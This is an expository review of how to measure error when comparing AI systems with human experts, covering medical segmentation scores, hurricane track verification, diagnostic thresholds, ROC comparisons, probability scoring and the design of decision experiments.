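4. Set a tolerance. The best source is harm, as with the radius of the lump. If nobody knows how large an error does harm, the evaluator can use the amount by which qualified experts differ from one another. That shows what is achievable but not what is safe, and it gives the most generous tolerance where experts disagree most.

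5. Write all this down before scoring anything, so that nobody can pick the metric that favors one side. Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, recommend choosing the metrics even before development starts. They also suggest taking a target from experts' performance. If pathologists detect about 93% of lymphomas, for example, the developers could require 94%.

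Pacholec and colleagues report that researchers suspect poorly chosen metrics are a significant cause of AI failures in clinics. This is plausible, but their paper cites no count of such failures.

### What the score rewards

The metric also affects which answer a participant should give. Suppose a nurse and a program must each give a single number for how many days a hospital patient will stay. Out of every five such patients, three stay 2 days, one stays 4 days and one stays 20 days, and both have this information.

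| Answer | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Share within one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (the median) | 4.0 | 65.6 | 60% |
| 3 days | 4.2 | 58.6 | 80% |
| 6 days (the mean) | 5.6 | 49.6 | 0% |

Absolute error rewards the median. Raising the answer by a small amount *d* adds *d* to the error for every patient who stays less long than that, and removes *d* for every patient who stays longer. It therefore pays to raise the answer only while more than half of the patients stay longer. Squared error rewards the mean, because for an answer *x* and an uncertain outcome *Y* with mean *μ*,

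E(*x* − *Y*)² = (*x* − *μ*)² + Var(*Y*),

and only the first term depends on the answer. A tolerance rewards the middle of whichever window catches the most outcomes. Here that is 3 days, although no patient stays exactly 3 days.

If the nurse answers 2 and the program answers 6, their answers reflect the same knowledge, but each metric makes one of them look better informed. The program often has an advantage because its developers usually train it to minimise a particular error, while the nurse has to guess what "best estimate" means. The scoring rule is part of the instructions, so the inputs match only if both sides have it.

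Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how badly this can go wrong by simulating an asset whose value swings widely from day to day and comparing three forecasters over 100,000 days. The "statistician" knows how the values arise and forecasts the true mean each day. The "optimist" always forecasts 5 and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

| Metric | Statistician | Optimist | Pessimist |
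|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 5.07 | 22.73 | 7.61 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.97 | 4.35 | 0.96 |
| Mean relative error (miss divided by forecast) | 0.97 | 0.87 | 19.24 |

The pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, and the optimist has the lowest relative error, although neither of them looks at any data. A forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge and also knows that forecasts will be scored on absolute error will report the median instead, which is 0.455 times the mean. This lowers the absolute error to 0.86, clearly below that of the other forecasters.

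The absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the true value, is worse still. A positive forecast that is too low is never off by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be off by any amount, so the metric rewards very low forecasts. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's score was about 18 times better than the statistician's. In three of the four business surveys Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used this metric.

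Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring rule in advance or asking for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and using a metric that rewards it. An evaluator can request a median without using the word, by asking for the number of days that the patient is as likely to exceed as not. Reporting several metrics is fine if they all reward the same quantity. Otherwise, participants should be able to give a separate answer for each metric. Gneiting cites the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates by both squared error and absolute percentage error, although no single set of estimates can minimise both.

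The problem is small when the uncertainty is symmetric, because the mean and the median are equal. An expert measuring the thickness of a heart wall is about as likely to read too high as too low, so the instructions matter little. They matter a great deal for hospital stays, costs and survival times, where a few values are much larger than the rest.

### Outlines for radiotherapy

Before a patient has radiotherapy for head and neck cancer, an expert has to outline the nearby healthy organs on a CT scan so that the treatment can spare them. This can take four hours or more. In *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy*, Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2018) trained a program at DeepMind to outline 21 organs and compared it with radiographers, who normally draw these outlines.

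The usual metric for outlines is the Dice score, which measures overlap. If *A* is the region inside the program's outline, *B* is the region inside the reference outline, and |*A*| is the volume of *A*, then

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|).

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. Nikolov and colleagues argue that it suits radiotherapy poorly, partly because it depends on the size of the organ, whereas the harm depends on the error in millimetres. The organs in their study ranged from the cochlea in the inner ear, at about 65 cubic millimetres, to the brain, at about 1,400,000. If we treat both as spheres and draw each outline 1 mm too far out all round, the Dice score is 0.98 for the brain and 0.53 for the cochlea.

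Their other objection is that overlap doesn't reflect the work of correcting an outline. An expert would review the program's outlines before treatment, so the program saves time only where its border can stay as it is. Nikolov and colleagues therefore proposed the surface Dice score, which compares the borders instead of the volumes. Let *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> be the two surfaces, and let *S*<sub>A</sub><sup>τ</sup> be the part of *S*<sub>A</sub> that lies within a tolerance *τ* of *S*<sub>B</sub>, and the reverse for *S*<sub>B</sub><sup>τ</sup>. Then

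surface Dice = (|*S*<sub>A</sub><sup>τ</sup>| + |*S*<sub>B</sub><sup>τ</sup>|) / (|*S*<sub>A</sub>| + |*S*<sub>B</sub>|),

where the bars now stand for surface area. A score of 0.95 means that about 95% of the border can stay and 5% needs redrawing.

In an invented example, an organ's true outline on one slice of the scan is a square with sides of 100 mm, and the tolerance is 2 mm. Because the slice is flat, the Dice score uses areas and the surface score uses lengths.

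| Program's outline | Dice | Surface Dice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm too far out all the way round | 0.94 | 0 |
| Exact, except for a false bulge 30 mm wide and 50 mm long | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The two outlines have almost the same Dice score. But an expert would have to redraw all of the first, and could fix the second by cutting off the bulge.

The surface score is a good choice only because someone checks the outlines. It counts a border 3 mm out of place the same as one 50 mm out, since both need redrawing. If a hospital planned treatment directly from the program's outlines, the bulge could be the more dangerous error, and the largest distance between the borders would be a better measure.

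Nikolov and colleagues had several experts outline the same seven scans, and set the tolerance for each organ at the distance that covered 95% of the gaps between their outlines. An expert who differs from the reference by a typical amount would therefore score about 0.95. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguity about where an organ ends may widen the tolerance and so raise the program's score.

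The main test used 24 scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data. One radiographer outlined each organ and another checked the outline. Two different radiographers and a specialist oncologist produced the reference outlines. The program came within 5 percentage points of the radiographers' surface score on 19 of the 21 organs and did worse on the brainstem and the right lens. The researchers explain that the lens matters less in practice because patients are unlikely to look in the same direction during treatment as they did during the scan.

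The program does less well on the Dice scores from the same test. Under the same 5-point limit, it would also have fallen short on the left lens (80.0% against 87.2%) and the right tear gland (60.6% against 66.5%), though it would have been clearly better than the radiographers on the right cochlea (80.8% against 72.0%). These organs are all so small that a fraction of a millimetre can change their Dice scores by several points, so the surface score is probably the better guide to how much editing the outlines need.

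Two reasons for caution remain. The researchers say they chose the 5-point limit "given the variations of performance differences", which sounds as if they had already seen the results. They also had not yet tested whether a higher surface score saves experts time, which was the reason for inventing it.

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), written by a large international group of image analysis specialists, gives more general guidance. Evaluators begin with a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of the task. It records whether the boundary, volume or centre of a structure matters most, how small the structures are compared with the pixels, and whether the program might correctly find nothing. If it might, evaluators need to decide in advance how to score that case, because the Dice score of two empty outlines is 0 divided by 0. They then use the fingerprint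 to follow a decision tree to suitable metrics.

Maier-Hein and colleagues describe three common mistakes. Evaluators sometimes measure overlap when the task is to find every object. If a patient has tumours of 10 and 0.1 cubic centimetres, a program that outlines the large one perfectly and misses the small one has a Dice score of 0.995. Evaluators also use the Dice score for very small structures, which leads to the effect seen in the cochlea. And they average over images when some patients have many more images than others, so a few patients dominate the result.

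### Where the hurricane went

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has scored its own forecasts for decades, and now scores AI models alongside them. Every six hours during a storm, NHC forecasters predict where its centre will be at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* that, after the season, staff compare each predicted position with the "best track", a smoothed record of the storm's path that the NHC draws up once the storm is over. The track error is the distance between the two positions along the Earth's surface, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

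Some seasons are harder than others, so the NHC also compares each error with that of a simple baseline model called CLIPER5. This model knows how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving, but nothing about the state of the atmosphere. If *e*<sub>b</sub> is the baseline's error and *e*<sub>f</sub> is the forecast's,

skill = 100 × (*e*<sub>b</sub> − *e*<sub>f</sub>) / *e*<sub>b</sub>.

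In the Atlantic in 2025, the official 48-hour forecast was off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline by 190.6, for a skill of 72%. The NHC narrowly missed its target of 52 nautical miles, which was set in advance under a federal law on government performance.

To compare forecasts fairly, the NHC scores them all on the same set of forecast times, which it calls a homogeneous comparison. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was not available for the first five eastern Pacific storms of 2025, so the comparison leaves those storms out for every forecast. The official five-day error in the eastern Pacific was 100.2 nautical miles over the whole season, but 111.9 on the cases that DeepMind's model also forecast. The model's error on those cases was 87.3 nautical miles, which is 22% lower than the official error on the same cases but only 13% lower than the official average for the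 season.

The NHC also adjusts for models that finish too late. For the forecast cycle that begins at 12:00, the official forecast comes out at 15:00, but the main American weather model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. The NHC therefore takes the model's 06:00 run and shifts it to start from the storm's observed position at 12:00. If the older run had put the storm 20 miles too far west by then, the NHC moves its later positions east to compensate. The comparison therefore uses only forecasts that were available by the deadline. The forecasters may still have fresher observations than the model did, so the comparison measures how useful the model is in practice rather than how accurate it would be with the same data.

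The table gives the average track errors, in nautical miles, for 2025, the latest season with final figures. DeepMind's forecast is the average of many runs of its model.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
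| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model was better at most of these times. The official forecast was better only at 120 hours in the Atlantic and, narrowly, at 24 hours in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the NHC in the Atlantic up to 72 hours. At 72 hours, its average error was 15 nautical miles, or 18%, smaller. That is more than a slight reduction, but it amounts to only 5 points of skill because both forecasts were so much better than the baseline. Reporting the difference in miles avoids arguing over whether it is slight and lets an emergency manager judge how much it matters.

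For a storm's maximum wind speed, however, the official forecast was more accurate than DeepMind's at all eight times in the eastern Pacific, and the two were close in the Atlantic. The contrast was sharper for the European weather centre's AI model, which also beat the official track forecasts in 2025 but had essentially no skill at predicting intensity, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), an article by the Florida television station Local 10. A ranking of hurricane models therefore applies only to the quantity on which they were compared.

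Figures for 2026 are still preliminary. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% below the official ones at five days, while its intensity forecasts were about level with the NHC's. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) took these figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the model was still ahead on track by mid-October. Little of this evidence comes from the Atlantic, which had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). After 2025 alone, the model's success could have been luck, since the best of a dozen models will always look good in hindsight. A second good year makes that explanation less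 likely.

### What an average distance leaves out

Average track error leaves out information that matters to people in a storm's path. A few very bad forecasts raise the average, and Cangialosi and colleagues found that the NHC's mean error was above its median at every forecast time. The average also ignores direction. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official five-day forecasts missed by 162 nautical miles on average. When direction is counted, so that opposite misses cancel, the average miss was 120 nautical miles towards the east-northeast. Most of the error was therefore a bias in that direction. In the previous five years the directional average was only 11 nautical miles, so the 2025 bias probably came from a few storms and was not a consistent tendency that forecasters could simply correct.

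Which forecast scores best also depends on whether distances are squared before averaging, as with the hospital stays. Suppose a storm has a 60% chance of passing east of an island and a 40% chance of passing west of it. The eastern track has the smallest expected distance, but the smallest expected squared distance comes from a track between the two, perhaps right over the island, where the storm is least likely to go. DeepMind's forecast averages many runs, which suits squared distance, so a different summary of the same runs might score slightly better on the NHC's metric, which averages unsquared distances.

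For someone deciding whether to evacuate, errors in the predicted place and time of landfall are more useful than the distance between the forecast and actual positions at a fixed hour. The company HurriLab scored forecasts of Hurricane Isaias this way after it struck Florida in October 2026. According to Lowry, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead and came closest to the actual place. The traditional physics-based models were too far west and at least 24 hours late. This comparison is more practical than an average error in nautical miles, but it covers only one storm.

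Forecasters also value consistency, because people find it hard to act on a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. The NHC accepts some loss of accuracy to avoid this. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much lower track errors than the official ones but changed far more from one to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Track error alone penalizes forecasters for the accuracy they give up for consistency. If consistency matters to users, evaluators should therefore measure it separately, for example by the average distance between successive forecasts for the same hour. Cangialosi and colleagues plot this kind of change between forecasts next to the track error.

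The NHC's forecast cone could supply a tolerance. Its circles around the predicted positions are each large enough to contain two-thirds of the official errors from the past five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 62 nautical miles at 48 hours and 200 at 120 hours. An evaluator could count how often a model's error stays within these distances, and a share clearly above two-thirds would be better than the forecasters' recent record. Like the radiotherapy tolerance, this one reflects what experts achieve, so a town deciding whether to evacuate may need a much smaller error.

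Forecasters see the models' output before they write the official forecast, so none of these comparisons is between a model and an unaided expert. Hogsett says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that forecasters began using the AI models as guidance during the 2025 season. The NHC had also helped Google develop its model. If forecasters moved their predictions towards DeepMind's when it was right, the official errors fell, and the table understates the gap between the model and an unaided forecaster.

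In the NHC's own track figures for 2025, at least one model beat the official forecast at most forecast times. This contradicts Hogsett's further claim that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, though that may have been true in earlier years. The figures measure whether forecasters improve on the best guidance they have. In 2025, forecasters would often have predicted track better by copying DeepMind's model, though they could not have known this in its first season. To find out how well they forecast without it, the NHC could ask a second forecaster to work on the same storms with everything except the AI models.

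## How is error measured when the answer is a decision or a diagnosis?

A yes-or-no answer can be wrong in two ways, and they rarely do equal harm. Missing a cancer lets it grow, while a false alarm causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, counts both mistakes equally, so the participant whose mistakes do more harm can still have the higher accuracy.

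### Fewer errors but more harm

Suppose a system and an expert each judge the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. The system has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, while the expert has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 5 | 180 | 185 | 81.5% |
| Expert | 20 | 45 | 65 | 93.5% |
| Someone who clears everybody | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |

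The expert makes about a third as many errors as the system. But someone who declared every patient healthy without examining them would also be more accurate than the system, so accuracy can be misleading when few patients are ill.

Suppose a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. The system's 5 misses and 180 false alarms then do as much harm as 5*k* + 180 false alarms, and the expert's 20 misses and 45 false alarms do as much harm as 20*k* + 45. The system does less harm when 15*k* > 135, which means *k* > 9.

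The same ratio fixes the decision threshold, the probability of illness above which a doctor should treat. If a patient is ill with probability *p*, withholding treatment has an expected harm of *pk*, and treating has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Treating is better when

*p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

A ratio of 9 therefore gives a threshold of 10%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* applies the same step to a ratio of 4, which gives 20%.

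The risk at which someone would act also implies how they weigh the two kinds of error. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors and patients will probably find it easier to name the risk at which they would act than to say how many times worse one error is than the other.

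The break-even ratio also depends on how common the disease is. If 500 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the system would miss 25 and raise 100 false alarms, while the expert would miss 100 and raise 25 false alarms. The system would then do less harm than the expert if a miss was worse than a false alarm. Test sets often have a far higher proportion of ill patients than a clinic does, so an evaluator should use the sensitivity and specificity from the test to calculate the harm at the clinic's own rate of disease.

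*Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* points out that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. An evaluator doesn't have to pick one for them. In their framework for comparing judges with a risk score, Ben-Michael and colleagues vary how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and find the ratios for which the data favor the judge, those for which they favor the algorithm, and those for which the data can't settle the matter. A hospital can use a finding that a system is better if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, because the hospital can decide whether that condition holds.

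### Two ways of weighting mistakes on eye scans

In a 2018 comparison by Kermany and colleagues, the weights changed the result. They trained a neural network to sort retinal scans into urgent referral, routine referral and observation, and compared it with six experienced ophthalmologists. According to Shaw's *AI, Transfer Learning, and Retinal Disease*, the 1,000 validation images came in equal parts from four groups: two with conditions that call for urgent referral, one with drusen (deposits under the retina, a reason for routine referral), and one that was healthy. Shen and colleagues report the scores.

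| | Network | Mean of six experts | Range of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 95.9% | 92.1% to 99.7% |
| Error weighted by harm | 6.6% | 4.8% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Sensitivity | 97.8% | 99.3% | 98.2% to 100% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 95.4% | 82% to 99.8% |

The network was slightly more accurate than the average expert, but the average expert did better once errors were weighted by harm, because even the least sensitive of the six experts missed fewer patients than the network did. If the sensitivity and specificity refer to urgent referral, with 500 urgent and 500 other images, the network missed 11 urgent cases and raised 13 false alarms, while the average expert missed 3.5 and raised 23. On those counts, the average expert does less harm if a miss is more than 1.33 times as bad as a false alarm, and few eye doctors would set the ratio lower than that for a disease that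 can quickly destroy sight.

At least one expert had a much higher weighted error than the network, so the result still doesn't clearly favor the experts. Shen and colleagues' review also reports the weighted errors without the penalties used to calculate them, so readers can't judge whether the penalties were reasonable or substitute their own.

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) explain in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* how they set penalties for wrong referrals. Their system and eight clinicians chose among four levels of urgency for 997 patients. For a patient with abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina, the penalty was roughly the number of weeks of treatment time that would be lost. Sending such a patient to observation only, with no further appointment, carried the maximum penalty of 100 points. The researchers set the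 other penalties relative to these and penalized needless urgency less than delay.

The system chose the wrong referral level for 5.5% of patients, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists, and its average penalty was lower than that of any of the eight clinicians. But De Fauw and colleagues had tuned the system's output partly to the penalty table, using separate scans. They report asking the clinicians for a referral decision and a list of features, but don't mention telling them about the penalties. Some of the system's lead on penalties may therefore come from tuning to a scoring rule that the clinicians apparently weren't given.

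De Fauw and colleagues also published a confusion matrix for the system and for each clinician, a table showing how often each combination of right answer and given answer occurred, such as urgent patients sent for routine referral. Anyone who disagrees with the penalties can apply different ones to the same counts, so every comparison with more than two possible answers should include these tables.

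### ROC curves and the average expert

Most systems produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it counts as a yes. A lower cut-off catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged at every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

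An expert who answers yes or no gives only one point on such a plot. The system and the expert with 1,000 cases might be equally good at telling ill patients from healthy ones and differ only in how readily they diagnose illness. Raising the system's cut-off could then give it the same sensitivity and specificity as the expert.

Researchers often draw the system's whole ROC curve and mark the "average expert" as a point at the experts' mean sensitivity and mean specificity. This favors the system, because the curve bulges upwards and the average of two points on it falls below it, on the straight line between them. Suppose one expert has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and another has the reverse. Their average is 87.5% on both measures. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width, the ROC curve through both experts' points reaches a sensitivity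 of 91% at a specificity of 87.5%. A system exactly as good as both experts would therefore appear more than three percentage points better than their average in sensitivity.

*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) cites a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing AI with humans used such averages. The 2018 melanoma study by Haenssle and colleagues also compared its network's ROC curve with the mean of 58 dermatologists, so part of the network's 11-point lead in specificity on the images alone may come from the averaging.

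Oakden-Rayner and Palmer take their remedy from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, where researchers already have to combine studies of a medical test that used different cut-offs. They treat each expert as one study, enter that expert's true and false positives and negatives into standard software, and fit a summary ROC curve through all the experts' points. They can then compare the area under that curve with the system's AUC. They applied this method to several well-known comparisons.

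| Task | System's AUC | Experts' summary AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Any abnormality on knee MRI | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays, 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the point for the average dermatologist lay inside the network's curve, which made the network look better. But only 4 of the 22 dermatologists were worse than that point. The pneumonia study's developers had reported that their network was significantly better than the average radiologist. But because the study had only four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's interval is wide enough to include the network's score.

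The new figures are stronger evidence against the original comparisons than evidence that dermatologists are superior. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the experts' results off published graphs by eye. The area under the summary curve also covers levels of specificity at which no expert worked, where the curve depends on the statistical model rather than the experts' answers. The methods come from a field in which each study has its own patients, but most of these experts judged the same images. Easy images would have improved all their results together, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

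Evaluators have other ways to avoid the average. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) compares a mammography program with one radiologist, whose AUC was the sixth-highest of twelve. This avoids averaging, but the result then depends on one person's habits. Experts can also rate their suspicion on a scale with at least five levels, which gives each expert a full ROC curve. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that this is an unfamiliar task for doctors who normally report only "present" or "absent". A simpler method is to read the system's sensitivity at each expert's own specificity, subtract that expert's sensitivity, and average the differences. In the example with two experts, both differences are zero, which is the correct result.

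A hospital, however, buys a program with a cut-off already set. Comparing the whole curve with experts shows how well the program ranks patients, but also lets someone pick the most favorable cut-off after seeing the results. To support a claim about the product, the developers should use other cases to set the cut-off before the test.

### Scoring probabilities

A program or an expert can also answer with a probability, such as a 30% chance of cancer. The usual metric is then the Brier score, which is the squared error applied to probabilities. If *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the patient turns out to be ill and 0 otherwise, the score for that case is (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better.

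A doctor gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. This is because squared error rewards reporting the mean, as with the hospital stays, and the mean of *y* is the probability that the patient is ill. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, call a scoring rule proper if nobody can expect to do better by reporting something other than their true belief. Absolute error fails this condition because it rewards doctors for reporting probabilities more extreme than they believe. A doctor who believes the risk is 30% expects an absolute error of 0.42 if she reports 30%, but only 0.30 if she reports 0%.

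A proper score can still favor the more harmful participant, a problem reflected in the title of *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. If we treat the yes-or-no answers on the 1,000 cases as probabilities of 1 and 0, the Brier score is the share of errors. It is 0.185 for the system and 0.065 for the expert, and these values stay the same no matter how harmful a miss is.

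The reason becomes clear if we write the Brier score as a sum over decision thresholds. At a threshold *t*, charge 1 − *t* for a miss and *t* for a false alarm, which is the ratio of harms that *t* implies. An ill patient with a stated probability *p* counts as a miss at every threshold above *p*, and a healthy one as a false alarm at every threshold below it. Doubling the charges and adding them up over all thresholds gives

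∫<sub>*p*</sub><sup>1</sup> 2(1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *p*)² for the ill patient, and ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*</sup> 2*t* d*t* = *p*² for the healthy one.

The Brier score gives equal weight to every decision threshold from 0 to 1, including those above 0.5, which are appropriate only when a false alarm is worse than a miss. Hardly anyone screening for cancer would use such a threshold.

Net benefit uses only the threshold that matters to the user. With *n* patients and a threshold *t*,

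net benefit = (true positives)/*n* − (false positives)/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The last factor weights each false alarm by how bad it is relative to a missed patient. At a threshold of 5%, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so 19 false alarms cancel out one patient correctly found. The table shows the formula's results for the 1,000 cases, including the result of treating everyone.

| Threshold | Harm of a miss, in false alarms | System | Expert | Treat everyone |
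|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.050 | 0.069 | −0.125 |

The system and the expert do equally well at a threshold of 10%, which corresponds to a ratio of 9. At a threshold of 5%, using the system instead of the expert is worth about as much as finding eight more ill patients per 1,000 without any extra false alarms.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, from October 2026, uses one to test a program that helps decide which heart patients should go directly to an invasive examination. The paper compares the program with referring everyone and referring no one, and gives the consequences per 1,000 patients at five thresholds between 5% and 30%. A program that doesn't do better than both of these policies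 at a clinic's threshold has no value there, even if it outperforms the experts.

Decision curves can unfairly favor a system over experts. A system that produces probabilities can give different yes-or-no answers as the threshold changes, while an expert's "treat" or "don't treat" answers stay the same. For a fair comparison, the experts should also give probabilities or know the threshold before they answer.

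Like boundary regret, net benefit ignores differences in probability that don't cross the threshold. That suits a hospital with one fixed decision to make. If many people with different thresholds will use the probabilities, the Brier score is a sensible addition.

### Grading a diagnosis written in words

When participants write their diagnoses freely, someone has to decide whether "blood clot in the lung" matches "pulmonary embolism", and how much credit to give a near miss. The Bond score is a common scale for this. The physician William Bond and his colleagues used it in 2012 to compare programs that suggest lists of possible diagnoses.

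| Score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The right diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close |

Averaging these scores is hard to justify because two lists that might have helped (3 and 3) average higher than a correct list and a useless one (5 and 0). Evaluators therefore often choose a cut-off and report the share of cases that reach it, as Brodeur and colleagues did with scores of 4 and 5.

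The cut-off should depend on what the doctor would do next, and diagnoses with similar names can need very different treatment. Bacterial meningitis can kill within days without antibiotics, while most cases of viral meningitis clear up without them. A clot in a leg vein and a clot in the lung are different diagnoses, yet most patients with either receive the same blood-thinning drugs. Instead of comparing names, a grader can ask whether a doctor who believed the answer would give the patient the wrong treatment or miss an urgent test. The evaluators should write down examples for each grade before they see any answers, since graders will otherwise apply the cut-off differently.

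To check human graders, an evaluator has two of them score the same answers without knowing who wrote them. The relevant measure is how often the two graders put an answer on the same side of the cut-off. Graders who give a 4 and a 5 still agree on the result if both scores fall on the same side. Brodeur and colleagues' graders often gave different scores, but this may have mattered less for the share of correct diagnoses.

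An AI grader is cheaper than a doctor, and Microsoft's DxO study used one. Researchers can compare its verdicts with doctors' on a sample of answers, but high overall agreement can hide a bias. Suppose a system and an expert are each right on 60% of cases, and the AI grader accepts 95% of right answers from either. It also accepts 5% of the expert's wrong answers, which are short and blunt, and 20% of the system's, which are long and plausible. The grader would then score the expert at 59% and the system at 65%, although they are equally accurate.

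| | Truly right | Accepted by the AI grader | Grader's verdict is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| System | 60% | 65% | 89% |

The grader's mistakes give the system a false six-point lead, even though the grader is correct on 92% of all answers. Evaluators should therefore measure the grader's error rates on right and wrong answers separately, for both the system and the experts. They can then use those rates to correct the scores. If the grader accepts a share *a* of right answers, a share *b* of wrong answers and a share *m* of all answers, the true share of right answers is (*m* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). For the system, this gives (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 60%.

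### Judging people by a rule they never heard

All these metrics may be unfair to the experts. The expert with 1,000 cases does more harm than the system if a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. But if nobody told her that ratio, she may have judged the cases well by a different one.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, the published version of their paper on decision theory, turn this into a general rule. Researchers may call people's decisions biased or flawed only if the experiment gave them enough information to work out the best decision. A participant in such an experiment has to know

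- which outcomes are possible,
- which actions are available,
- how the researchers will score each action under each outcome, and
- enough to work out how likely each outcome is, given what is on the screen.

People often don't know how common the disease is. Suppose a participant is told that the system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and learns nothing about each of the 1,000 patients except whether the system raised an alarm. If 100 of the patients are ill, an alarm is right 95 times out of 275, or 35% of the time. If 500 are ill, it is right 83% of the time. A participant who considers all mistakes equally bad should ignore the alarm in the first group and follow it in the second. Without knowing how common the disease is, the participant has to guess whether to follow the alarm, and a researcher who reports "over-reliance on AI" is mistaking a wrong guess for too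 much trust in the system.

The best decision given the available information can also turn out badly. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a participant who rightly takes an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely enough, but then it doesn't rain. For the same reason, they recommend comparing people with the best score anyone could reach from the information provided, which may be well below 100%. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and the alarm is the only information available, the most accurate policy is to clear everybody, which is right 90% of the time.

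A review of 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, examined how often researchers meet this standard. The standard applied to 39 of the experiments, all of which drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions. Ten of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in only some. Another four described their procedure too vaguely to tell. In 25 studies, the researchers rewarded participants by one rule and analysed their answers by another.

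Two of the three authors divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree. The experiments are also several years old and come from computing conferences, not medical journals. But changing a few verdicts would not alter the conclusion that most of these studies faulted people for not meeting a standard they had never been given.

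Hullman and colleagues argue that leaving payoffs out of an experiment doesn't bring the real ones into the laboratory. They are answering the objection that real decisions seldom come with stated payoffs, so we may learn little about radiology, for example, from an experiment that states them. A voter may go to the polls to feel like a good citizen, but that motive is absent when the same person clicks "vote" in an online study. Participants then make different guesses about what the researchers want, and the results mix those guesses with differences in skill. Researchers can still leave the payoffs open to learn what people value, or to show in a randomized experiment that an AI tool raised accuracy, but they can't conclude that people without the tool decided badly.

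This reply is convincing for volunteers in an online study but weaker for experts. A radiologist's sense of how bad it is to miss a tumour comes from years of training, professional guidelines and the threat of lawsuits, and she probably keeps some of it during a test. If she is given a different ratio, she may give answers she would never give in the clinic. The new ratio may also not work, because people don't always understand or follow a scoring rule.

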